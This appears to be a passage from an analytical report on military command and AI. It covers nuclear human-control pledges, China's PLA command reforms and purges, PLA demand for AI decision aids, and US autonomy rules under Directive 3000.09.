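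A state might also automate to make its nuclear threats more effective, a reason that has nothing to do with its officers. Schwartz and Horowitz asked more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and was threatening a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. Some read that people controlled the Russian weapons, and others that an automated system would launch them. Automation made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the threat. It made members of parliament nine points more likely to favour backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable.

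Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that such threats may be more credible from autocracies known to distrust their armed forces. Their experiment did not test this, and the Soviet Union did not use Perimeter to make such threats. It kept the system secret, so Perimeter could retaliate if the leadership was killed but could do little to deter an attack.

### Pledges of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Japan Times (2024) reported in May 2024 that an American official was urging China and Russia to make a similar commitment. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

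The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, records statements by seven of the nine nuclear states and has no entry for Israel or North Korea. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment to keep a human in the loop in May 2026. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Pakistan supports the principle of human control and has urged the other nuclear states to endorse it.

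The pledges are vaguer than they sound. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that states have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight. Perimeter with a duty officer in its bunker and American predelegation would both probably satisfy most of the pledges. Like terms such as "human in the loop", the pledges mostly don't specify which human decides. Most also don't prevent software from producing the warning that person acts on, although the American, British and French wording covers actions that inform the decision as well as those that carry it out.

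No treaty makes these statements binding. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the review conference ended without an agreed document, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. Scharre and Depp find in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon is giving priority to other uses of AI, so the pledges may be restraining little in the United States for now. In December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

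North Korea has moved in the other direction, at least in its public statements. Under a September 2022 law, it will launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't make clear whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would, on orders they already held.

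## China's debate over giving junior commanders more freedom

China's leaders keep nuclear decisions to themselves and direct conventional forces closely, but they complain that many officers cannot make decisions. In 2015 Xi Jinping and other leaders began to criticise the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, decide what to do, deploy troops or deal with surprises. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) describes a surge of more realistic exercises in response, though Chinese military writers still admit that the problem is not fully solved. Commanders who lack these skills are poor candidates for mission command, but they may lack them partly because their superiors have rarely let them make decisions.

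### Two leaders in every unit

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not to the Chinese state, and the party shares command of its units. *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army paper, explains how this works in the ground forces. From the company upwards, each unit has a commander, who handles tactics and operations, and a political officer of equal authority, who handles morale, discipline and party education. The unit's party committee votes on major decisions, with the political officer as secretary and the commander as his deputy. Both officers are supposed to accept the result.

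The staff draws up a battle plan, the party committee reviews it, the political officer approves it for the party, and the commander gives final approval. In an emergency, either the commander or the political officer can decide alone, knowing that the committee will review the decision afterwards.

The political officer also monitors the commander, much as Feaver's inspectors do, and reports on the commander's loyalty through a separate chain of political officers. Wortzel (2024), in *The PLA and Mission Command*, thinks the political officer tends to dominate the partnership because he controls promotions and the files on everyone's political reliability, including the commander's. But the political officer is also an agent, so the party has to monitor him too. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, notes that political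 officers seem especially prone to corruption and that Xi has tightened supervision of them in particular.

Most Western analysts treat this arrangement as a weakness. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, expect it to cause confusion in combat and limit initiative. *Should Modern Western Militaries* (2026) partly defends it, arguing that a well-designed commissar system could tie operations more closely to political goals. Political officers might also make delegation easier, because the party has less reason to worry about what a submarine captain does out of contact with Beijing if someone it trusts is aboard.

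### Too much freedom for generals

Xi's reforms began with the senior generals, who in the party's view had too much freedom. Lim (2024), in *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?*, argues that the party had delegated too much authority to the army and supervised it too little. Under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, two generals largely ran the PLA as vice chairmen of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands it. Wirth writes that promotions were for sale at every level of the officer corps. One of the two generals, Xu Caihou, was responsible for discipline and refused to open investigations even when Hu ordered them.

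The Chairman Responsibility System gives the commission's chairman, now Xi, authority over all major decisions. The party wrote it into its constitution in October 2017. Xi's orders go from the commission's joint operations centre to five regional theatre commands, which direct the army, navy, air force and conventional missile units in their areas. The offices that investigate officers, audit accounts and enforce military law report to a General Office, which also checks that the PLA follows Xi's directives. In January 2026 China removed two of its most senior generals, and official newspapers accused them of offences that included undermining the system, according to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026).

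Party control of the army is now largely Xi's personal control. Wirth notes that Xi is the only member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, who also sits on the military commission. In *Can Xi Jinping Control the PLA?*, Wuthnow argues that Xi has largely preserved the army's autonomy from the rest of the party leadership, partly to consolidate his own power. This affects the theory's prediction, because China has been moving from secure single-party rule towards the personal rule that Talmadge associates with strong fears of a coup.

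In *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, Heath (2025) interprets the PLA's centralized command as coup-proofing that makes the PLA less effective in war. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* counters that the PLA is focused on fighting foreign enemies, with exceptions such as the Hong Kong garrison and the border forces. Both can be right, since a military built for foreign wars can still have a chain of command designed to protect its ruler.

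Reformers inside the PLA are asking for captains and colonels to have more power. This does not necessarily conflict with taking power away from a few senior generals.

### The reformers' case

In a RAND newsletter, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) summarise their October 2025 study of Chinese military writings, *Mission Command with Chinese Characteristics?*. They find that PLA writers expect new technology and large volumes of battlefield data to put growing demands on decision-makers. Some of these writers want lower commanders to take over part of the work, so that decisions come faster and units can keep fighting if their headquarters is destroyed or its signals are jammed.

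Wortzel examines several of the texts. In March 2021 an article in *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, defined mission command essentially as Western militaries do. In 2022 four officers published a longer study in *China Military Science*, the journal of the academy that advises the Central Military Commission. They traced mission command through four stages of US Army doctrine, beginning in 1905, and implied that the PLA should perhaps adopt it.

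The four officers took political precautions by quoting Friedrich Engels on the importance of people over weapons, Mao Zedong on the skill of commanders, and Xi on initiative, and by presenting mission command as a sign of confidence in Marxist dialectical reasoning. Wortzel takes the article's publication as evidence that at least some senior officers think the dual command system may need reconsideration. He also notes that the officers never asked why the US Army had to keep explaining mission command to its own officers.

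Wortzel has weaker evidence of what the PLA does in practice. In a 2018 exercise, trainee sergeants ran a whole missile battery instead of carrying out an instructor's orders at their own posts. *PLA Daily* called this a small first step, and Wortzel counts it as teaching mission command. But the trainees were learning one another's jobs, and someone who can do every job in a battery may still not be allowed to change its plan.

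Defense News reports that mission command has appeared in selected units, such as special forces and warships in distant waters. These units often operate where headquarters cannot easily direct them, so the PLA may be starting where centralized command works worst. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, one of the RAND researchers, told the outlet that some units were experimenting with mission command in exercises but that it was unclear how widely the PLA was adopting it.

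### Three possible futures

The RAND researchers think adoption will probably be uneven and incomplete. The party prefers centralized control, and consultation between commanders and political officers slows decisions. The PLA also tends to micromanage, so front-line units could receive autonomy in name only. The study describes three ways the debate could end.

| Future | What the PLA does | Expected result |
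|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | Beijing trusts its officers with more authority | Faster, more adaptable forces that are harder to paralyse, and perhaps leaders more willing to fight |
| Stunted adoption | Top leaders approve, but mid-level commanders do not trust their subordinates | Some units perform well, while others exceed their authority |
| Continued centralization | The party puts political control first | Slower, less flexible decisions |

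Stunted adoption could be the most dangerous outcome in a crisis, because the PLA would have given up some control without gaining reliable junior commanders. A ship's captain might then confront a foreign vessel more aggressively than Beijing wanted. The researchers advise Washington to keep communication channels with Chinese military leaders open in case that happens.

Stunted adoption would also encourage "skip-echelon command", in which senior commanders bypass intermediate levels. A theatre commander might, for example, send an order straight to a battalion without going through its brigade. The order arrives sooner, but the battalion commander has no more freedom than before, and the brigade commander may not know what his own troops are doing. According to Defense News, the full study also predicts more skip-echelon command if Beijing keeps centralized command. Outside observers who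 saw an increase in such orders therefore could not tell from that alone whether adoption was stunted or Beijing had kept centralized command.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga says that PLA advocates of mission command would promise Beijing both decentralized execution and party control "when it matters". But nobody can be sure beforehand when it will matter. Nuclear, space and cyber forces would probably stay under tight control even if other units gained more freedom. A clear division like this is easier to enforce than a general instruction to use initiative.

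### Has the PLA already changed?

Wirth and Kania both say the Chinese army has reorganised thoroughly, but they disagree about how much this has changed how its officers make decisions. In 2017 the PLA restructured its army corps, replacing most divisions and regiments with brigades of 5,000 to 6,000 soldiers. The brigades' battalions combine infantry, armour and supporting firepower, and Wirth says the PLA organised both brigades and battalions to operate largely independently.

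Wirth thinks party discipline works against this design. Xi insists on strict obedience and has made defence policy more personal than at any time since Mao. Officers at every level therefore tend to pass responsibility upwards instead of using their own authority. Political study takes up 20 to 40 per cent of working hours, depending on a person's position. Wirth also reviewed about 250 Chinese-language sources on exercises and found that full-scale training still dealt mainly with coordination within a single service. He expects the PLA to need a new generation of commanders before it can fully carry out the joint operations it plans.

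Kania disputes the common view that the PLA is too rigid to adapt. In *Command Confrontation*, she finds that it stresses unified command at the strategic level and in coordinating joint operations, but also wants front-line commanders to use "subjective initiative". The theatre commands appear to be training to mix the two styles according to the mission and the level of command. Her Harvard dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, argues that Chinese leaders weigh political risk against military benefit when they adjust command in this way. It attributes the PLA's changes mainly to military and scientific experts' ideas about future technology, which would help explain why the PLA changed so much without a recent war to learn from.

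The reorganisation supports Kania's claim that the PLA can adapt, but it is weaker evidence that colonels now decide more for themselves. The phrase "subjective initiative" is also inconclusive, because Soviet writers praised initiative too and, as Kern found, did not mean changing a superior's plan. Better evidence would be what happens to a Chinese battalion commander who departs from his orders for a good reason and fails. If the party committee punishes him, Wirth's prediction is likely to hold even if his battalion is formally independent.

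Experts disagree about what the PLA's doctrine requires. Wirth says it prescribes mission command, while Wortzel sees no sign that the PLA has formally accepted the idea. The PLA put a new outline for joint operations into effect in November 2020 but never published it, so outsiders must infer its contents from official statements.

The answer matters to American planners. In 2021 CNAS, a Washington research organisation, advised the Pentagon to learn to fight with damaged networks, because it thought highly centralized Chinese and Russian forces might cope less well. Jones and colleagues still recommend attacking the PLA's networks to turn commanders against political officers and one level of command against another. If Kania is right, such attacks would achieve less than their planners hope.

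### Headquarters or the front?

Suppose a battalion's drone spots an enemy launcher. The video can go to theatre headquarters, where a general sees what the battalion commander sees and tells him when to fire. Alternatively, software on the battalion's own computers can identify the launcher, work out which weapons are in range and propose a plan, which the battalion commander can act on without asking anyone. Both methods use much the same sensors and software, but they differ in who has permission to act. If the enemy jams the link to headquarters, the general loses the video, while the battalion can carry on if it has both the software and the authority.

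China has spent decades building links that make the first method possible. Its work on what it calls command automation began in 1973 with a pilot project in the missile forces. The early systems could not share information well, so in the 2000s the PLA began developing a common command platform for all services. The Information Support Force, created in 2024, now manages the networks through which the Central Military Commission can direct operations down to the tactical level. Better networks would make skip-echelon command easier.

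Analysts interviewed in Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* disagree about whether AI will favour centralised or delegated command. Sidharth Kaushal, of the Royal United Services Institute, accepts a coherent case for an all-powerful theatre commander who receives data from everywhere. But he expects a capable enemy to attack such a hub, and thinks better processing will move key decisions towards the front. A small forward headquarters could use AI to plan operations that once needed a large staff. Alexander Kott, formerly chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, expects a mixture of the two. Two soldiers with a drone can now do a great deal of damage alone, but someone higher up still has to coordinate missiles and cyberattacks launched from thousands of miles apart.

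Kevin Pollpeter, of the research organisation CNA, told Breaking Defense that PLA writers on information technology strongly favour giving authority to the lowest levels. The 2021 and 2022 articles on mission command are examples, as is a *PLA Daily* article of November 2024 on the initiative of front-line commanders. But when the same writers discuss AI, according to Pollpeter, they often imagine it as a chief of staff in a command post, offering options to a commander who then decides. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the same outlet that it was too early to know whether the ideas about giving front-line commanders more authority had any influence on China's military leaders.

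The texts that favor control by headquarters come from higher up. In 2016 the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department called for AI-supported decision-making as part of the new joint command system. Wortzel thinks Xi wants innovation in weapons and science but not in how officers carry out orders. On this interpretation, soldiers would follow central orders more closely and rely on automated systems for speed, so they would have little need to interpret a commander's intent. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Xi again urged both stronger political guidance and innovation. His call fits Wortzel's view but is too general to prove it.

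Some arguments in the Chinese press could support either side. An article in PLA Daily (2021) calls decisions based only on a commander's experience "dull and slow". It estimates that the cycle of observing, deciding and acting took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and says armed drones made it almost instantaneous in the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because striking one vehicle with a drone is a much smaller task than planning a campaign. The need for speed is a reason to let battalion commanders decide, but also to have headquarters write rules that machines apply on the spot.

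The second option would suit a ruler who wants units to act when they are cut off but does not trust their officers. The people on the spot would gain no freedom, as with the submarine drone under advance directives, unless the battalion commander could rewrite the rules himself. It is hard to tell from Chinese statements about human control whether he could. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched *PLA Daily* for articles that reserve the final decision for a human commander and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The search counted any human commander, whether a general in Beijing or a captain at the front.

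## China's purges and its search for AI decision aids

Xi Jinping has removed most of the generals who led the PLA in 2022, and the PLA is asking Chinese companies and laboratories for AI that can help commanders decide. Principal-agent theory suggests that distrust of officers might lead a ruler to favour machines. If it does, the link should be easy to see in China. But the PLA would probably want such software even if Xi trusted all his generals, because the US military is buying it too.

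### A commission of two

In 2022 the Central Military Commission had seven members, Xi and six officers. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into two of the officers, Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the head of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Lim calls them the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Three of the other four officers had already lost their seats. The only officer left, Zhang Shengmin, spent his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

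The purge continued through the year. In May two former defence ministers received suspended death sentences (The Jakarta Post, *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes two generals*, 2026). In June six more generals lost their seats in the national legislature (Phoebe Zhang, *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive*, 2026). On 21 September the party leadership expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu. According to the official findings, they had formed cliques, been disloyal to the party and taken huge bribes in return for promotions (Xinhua, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military*, 2026). Their cases are going to military prosecutors.

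The party's Central Committee, which has to confirm such expulsions, met from 26 to 29 October and confirmed 33 of them, 16 in military cases, according to China Military Online's *Communiqué of the Fifth Plenary Session* (2026, in Chinese). The English text, People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), credits Xi's leadership with removing "serious dangers" from the party, the state and the military. The committee also promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, but the communiqué names no new members of the military commission. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) confirms that Zhang and Xi are still the commission's only members.

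Lim had argued in August that one such meeting would be enough to refill the commission. Since Xi had not refilled it, Lim concluded that Xi either accepted the damage to readiness or had come to see the commission as largely ceremonial. The October meeting strengthens that argument. But Xi may also be waiting for the party congress due in the second half of 2027, when the party normally chooses new leaders.

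### Doubts about loyalty and doubts about skill

The best count of the purges below the commission comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, found that China had officially purged 36 generals and lieutenant generals since 2022. Another 65 had missed meetings they should have attended, which often means an investigation. These 101 officers had held about 52 per cent of the PLA's 176 senior posts, a total that Fravel, in *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, derives from the PLA's system of grades.

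Xi chose many of these men himself. Of the 35 officers he promoted to full general from 2020 onwards, 32 appear to have come under investigation. By his own standards, his screening of officers has failed. According to an article in China Leadership Monitor, the purges show both strength and weakness, since Xi can remove any powerful subordinate but cannot make the military bureaucracy behave professionally.

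In February, permanent appointees held only 11 of the 52 key posts that Lin and colleagues examined. Acting officers held 23, another 12 seemed to be vacant, and the status of six was unknown. Routine operations continued, and Chinese military activity around the region increased in 2025. Complex exercises suffered more. In 2024 the PLA launched large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of a perceived provocation, but in 2025 it took 19 days on one occasion and 12 on another. It also held only six exercises with Russia in 2025, down from 14, and none combined several services. Lin and colleagues think the missing leaders help explain this, though they note the number of exercises varies naturally from year to year.

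Xi thus has reason to doubt both his officers' loyalty and their skill, and each doubt calls for different software. If he fears that a general will betray him, he needs software that monitors the general or takes decisions out of the general's hands. A planning aid does neither, and might make a disloyal general more effective. If he fears that an acting commander lacks the skill for the job, a planning aid is the obvious choice. The purges worsen the shortage of skill even when Xi's motive is to remove disloyal officers, because most of the serving officers he removed came from the operational side of the PLA rather than its political side.

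### What the PLA is asking for

The PLA calls its adoption of AI "intelligentization", the third stage of a modernization plan that Xi summarised in 2020. The first stage, mechanization, gave the PLA modern ships, tanks and aircraft. The second, informatization, connected them through digital networks. Intelligentization means using AI to handle the resulting flood of data, speed up decisions and automate weapons.

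In *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul examined thousands of requests for bids that the PLA had published over the previous three years. They describe work on AI that can steer unmanned vehicles, coordinate drone swarms, detect cyberattacks, track ships and pick out targets on land, at sea and in space. The PLA also wants tools to make deepfakes and predict social unrest abroad. Many requests allow only a short time for development, so the PLA can try many cheap prototypes and drop those that fail.

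Another group of requests is for decision-support systems that help commanders anticipate an enemy's moves. Bresnick and colleagues write that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and worry that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. The researchers suggest that the PLA may be tempted to use these systems as an alternative to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". They fear that it would then rely too heavily on the software and misread diplomatic or military signals.

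The documents that Bresnick and colleagues studied are good evidence of what the PLA wants but weaker evidence of why, because an office ordering planning software doesn't have to explain what it thinks of the army's officers. Evidence of motive must come from other sources, such as the leadership's complaints about the "five incapables". Bresnick and colleagues also point out that many requests resemble American programmes, including plans for thousands of cheap drones and a network linking sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. The United States started those programmes without purging its generals, so the PLA might have made similar requests without a purge.

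A request also does not show what a unit received. The contractor may fail, the prototype may stay in a laboratory, or the army may field it with instructions that leave every decision to a person. The most sensitive purchases may never appear in public. A ruler worried about betrayal should first want software to monitor officers, and would probably keep it secret, so its absence from the public requests that Bresnick and colleagues describe proves little.

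### What PLA researchers write about

In a RAND study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers. The articles date from January 2024 to July 2025. Most of the research they reviewed concerns the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it, and a smaller part concerns logistics.

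RAND is more cautious than the article in *Foreign Affairs* about how much of this works yet. Units in several provinces have reported using AI to manage warehouses. But Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up command decisions, with no concrete use or published result. They regard the use of AI to make up for officers' shortcomings as something to watch for in future, and conclude that the PLA's interests do not differ markedly from those of other armed forces. Their evidence ends in mid-2025, and they often had only the abstract of an article, so they may have missed systems that the PLA was already testing.

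PLA authors who worry about weak commanders mostly want to train them. They propose standard courses on AI, collections of worked examples, and postings to civilian projects where officers could practise using the technology. Others want software to present its options in a form that suits the user. One writer in *PLA Daily* compared the equipment to a violin, which sounds only as good as its player. These authors also warn of "information cocoons", in which a commander stops looking for explanations beyond those the system offers. A military planning to work around its officers would have less reason to train them.

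Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles devoted to making military AI politically reliable, although other parts of the Chinese government have regulated the political content of AI output in some detail. This is some evidence against the prediction that an insecure ruler will worry about who controls his military's AI. The PLA may take political reliability for granted, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or its researchers may discuss it only in classified journals.

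### Counting assurances in PLA Daily

Lim's study covers a much longer period, from January 2018 to June 2026. He collected more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from those years and used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. He then searched their full text for combinations of words and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human the final decision or the responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides". Neither a person nor a trained classifier checked each article, so the counts measure how often certain language appears.

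The growth in these assurances since 2018 looks less striking beside the growth in AI coverage over the same years.

| Articles in *PLA Daily* | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Reserving the final decision for a human commander | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Assurances as a share of AI coverage | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

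If the assurances had grown only as fast as AI coverage, there would have been about 117 of them in 2025. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, which alone would have raised the number to about 135. So most of the increase comes from the paper publishing more about AI in command, and only a little from its writers giving the assurance more often in those articles. The assurances began years before the current purges, so they cannot have started as a reaction to them. Soviet officers gave very similar assurances in the 1960s.

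Lim finds that the paper's writers defend human command mainly with operational arguments, which outnumber arguments about party control by well over 20 to one. The writers argue that a machine cannot bear responsibility for a war. Lim warns, however, that officers can use operational language to protect their own standing against political interference. He concludes that if AI is replacing weak commanders, Xi is imposing the change on an institution that has publicly rejected it.

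That conclusion is open to question, because *PLA Daily* belongs to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and Lim himself says that nothing appears in it without authorization. Xi's own commission therefore permits the assurances, which makes them hard to read as the army's resistance to him. They may state the policy, or they may reassure officers and foreign governments while the actual policy is different.

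The paper's writers also differ on how much to hand over to AI. Wang and colleagues quote a January 2025 article in which two officers of an air defence brigade describe a system that works rather like a ride-hailing app. Commanders publish a list of targets, and the software compares the available weapons, assigns each strike and "autonomously" completes the kill chain. A human chooses the targets, but it is unclear whether anyone approves the individual shots. An article describing such a system could still count among Lim's 153 if it added that the commander has the final decision.

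### False reports as data

Lim's main argument is that the purges would distort the data from which AI decision aids learn. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to report success whether or not he achieved it. His report goes up the chain of command and into the databases the decision aids use. Commentators had already warned that the purges would leave Xi misinformed. Lim extends this warning to AI decision aids, in a military version of Yang's "authoritarian data problem".

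Suppose a brigade has 100 armoured vehicles, of which 65 run, but its commander reports 90. A planning aid then assigns the brigade a task that needs 80. A veteran general might know the commander and discount his figure, but software will accept it unless someone has trained it not to. In principle, it could learn to correct for exaggeration by comparing reports with results, but this fails if the brigade also invents its exercise results.

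Lim expects the damage to be concentrated in decision aids that use readiness assessments, personnel files and logistics records. He expects little damage to targeting and undersea tracking, which rely mainly on sensors. If he is right, AI will be least useful for Xi's greatest need, which is making up for commanders he doesn't trust.

The division is less clear in practice, because software that assigns weapons to targets needs data on which of its own side's launchers work, and that data may come from the same officers' reports. But sensors could replace some reports. A local commander has less opportunity to lie when a vehicle transmits its own engine data or a warehouse counts its stock automatically. The automated warehouses and AI equipment monitoring that interest the PLA could therefore reduce the problem Lim describes, although people can tamper with sensors too.

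Lim has some evidence that false reporting is a concern. Disciplinary rules that the Central Military Commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The phrase for data fabrication appeared in six *PLA Daily* articles in 2025 and in 24 in the first half of 2026. Articles linking AI to data quality rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. Lim found well over 100 articles that discuss AI and data integrity together, but none that connects the purges, or officers' fear of them, to bad data for military AI. He accepts that PLA experts may understand the connection but be unable to publish it.

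The rules and word counts don't show whether the purges have increased false reporting, because both could reflect a campaign against lying as easily as a rise in lying. An officer with 35 broken vehicles risks punishment for poor readiness if he tells the truth, and for fraud if he lies and inspectors find out. The purges have raised both penalties, so whether they make him more or less likely to lie depends on whether he expects an inspector to count the vehicles. Comparing reported readiness with the results of surprise inspections, before and after 2023, would test Lim's argument directly, but only the PLA could do it.

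### Substitutes for officers or better tools for them

Almost any Chinese leader would be modernizing the army with AI, so evidence that Xi wants to replace officers with machines has to be something that ordinary modernization would not produce.

| What to look at | If AI is a substitute for officers | If it is ordinary modernization |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Orders for decision aids jump after the purges, faster than orders for other AI | Orders for both grow together from before the purges |
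| Location | Most decision aids go to the commands that lost the most officers | They go wherever data and suitable tasks exist |
| Training | The PLA shortens training for commanders | It adds AI to their training |
| Vacant posts | Posts stay empty or lose their powers | New officers fill them and keep the powers |
| Disagreement | A commander must justify rejecting the software's advice | He may ignore it |

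The programme began before the present round of purges. Xi had made intelligentization a goal by 2020, and Lin and colleagues date the purges to about 2023. The purges could still have sped the programme up, but this is hard to test with the requests that Bresnick and colleagues studied. All of them were published in the three years before the article appeared, so few predate the purges.

Comparing parts of the PLA is more promising, because the purges hit some much harder than others. The Rocket Force lost all four of its past commanders. The Southern Theater Command lost its commander, its political commissar and five deputies. The air force lost far fewer leaders. If the Rocket Force and the southern command have since ordered many more decision aids than the air force, relative to their size and past orders, substitution becomes more plausible. Analysts would have to account for differences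 in their work, since a missile force may need planning software more than an air force does, regardless of any purges.

The evidence on training and appointments favours modernization. PLA authors want better-educated commanders, and Xi has been replacing purged officers with other officers. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, although acting or unconfirmed officers still seemed to hold many senior posts. The main exception is the two-man commission, where power has passed to Xi and his staff. There is no sign that any of it has passed to software. Lim also cites Joel Wuthnow's view that the disruption is temporary. Wuthnow worries more about the late 2020s, when he expects generals who are better qualified but lack the standing to contradict Xi.

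The rules for when an officer disagrees with the software would be the most revealing evidence, but outsiders know almost nothing about them. They matter because officers could come to depend on software without anyone having decided that they should. An acting commander with little experience, whose predecessor is in prison, has strong reasons to follow the recommendation on his screen. If he overrules it and the operation fails, he has to explain himself to a party committee, but if he follows it and fails, he can blame the software, much as Soviet officers could excuse a failure by showing that they had followed orders.

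## The United States: mission command, autonomy rules and the dispute with Anthropic

The US military is buying many of the same kinds of AI as the PLA, but its officers have, on paper, much more freedom. American doctrine favours mission command, Congress controls the budget, and companies can take the government to court. If democracy or decentralized command limits what a military hands over to AI, the effect should be visible in the United States.

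### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A weapon that picks its own target can comply if a commander who understands it decided to send it out. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input.

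New autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice. Before formal development, two under secretaries (for policy and for research and engineering) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. Before the weapon enters service, the same officials must agree again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or missions change substantially, which could happen often with software that developers keep updating. A few officials in Washington therefore decide which autonomous weapons captains may have, even though doctrine encourages captains to use their own judgment.

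The senior review isn't required for systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. Phalanx is one example. The directive as a whole excludes cyber weapons, mines and anything that is not a weapon system. Planning software that ranks targets for a general would therefore seem to need no review under it, although such software could affect far more attacks than a single armed drone. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, adds that the directive does not apply to the CIA or the police.

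Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises both versions for leaving "appropriate levels" undefined. Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider that people expect too much of it. He said it governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while separate rules and international humanitarian law make commanders responsible for the use of force. Annett and Giordano (2026) instead write in *Losing the Loop* that the directive requires human involvement in all operational engagements. The directive's wording supports Horowitz, but Annett and Giordano work at the Pentagon's National Defense University, so serving officers may well share their stricter reading.

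### Faster adoption under the same directive

An official told the Department of Defense's news service that the 2023 update was "a clarification, not a major change". That text was still in force in mid-2026, but related policy had changed quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. In June President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). In July Hegseth created a "direct reporting" manager for unmanned systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). He proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and a memo in early December set near-term deadlines for the plan, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets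 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

A change to targeting doctrine may matter more than the new offices. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Media: Pentagon Allows AI a Greater Role in Future Military Target Selection* (2026, in Chinese), relayed Western press reports about an internal Pentagon document. Humans initiate actions under current rules, but the revised doctrine reportedly allows for a later shift to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The account is second-hand and comes from an interested source. If accurate, it means the Pentagon is preparing for software to start an attack that a human could then stop.

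None of this reveals how much authority American weapons have in use.

### Mission command with software

American military writers mostly expect AI to strengthen mission command. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) imagine an infantry company in 2028. Its commander studies data from drones and satellites and sends a platoon to hold ground on the flank. Algorithms then suggest where to engage the enemy, and the platoon leaders refine these suggestions and give the orders. Kwon, then a serving major general, and Jensen think a soldier could eventually give a drone swarm its objective, purpose and limits, much as a superior gives a mission-type order. The software would then estimate the chance of success.

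This would work only if soldiers and software shared the same points of reference. Two officers who have studied the same battles will probably understand "secure the flank" in the same way, but a machine has to learn this from data. Jensen and Kwon therefore want the Army to record how its leaders make decisions in exercises and war games, and to teach every soldier how AI uses data.

The proposal makes the machine a subordinate but doesn't specify which commander it serves under. If the company commander gives the swarm its purpose, he gains firepower and discretion. But the same software would let a general do this from headquarters and bypass the company commander, as in the PLA's skip-echelon command.

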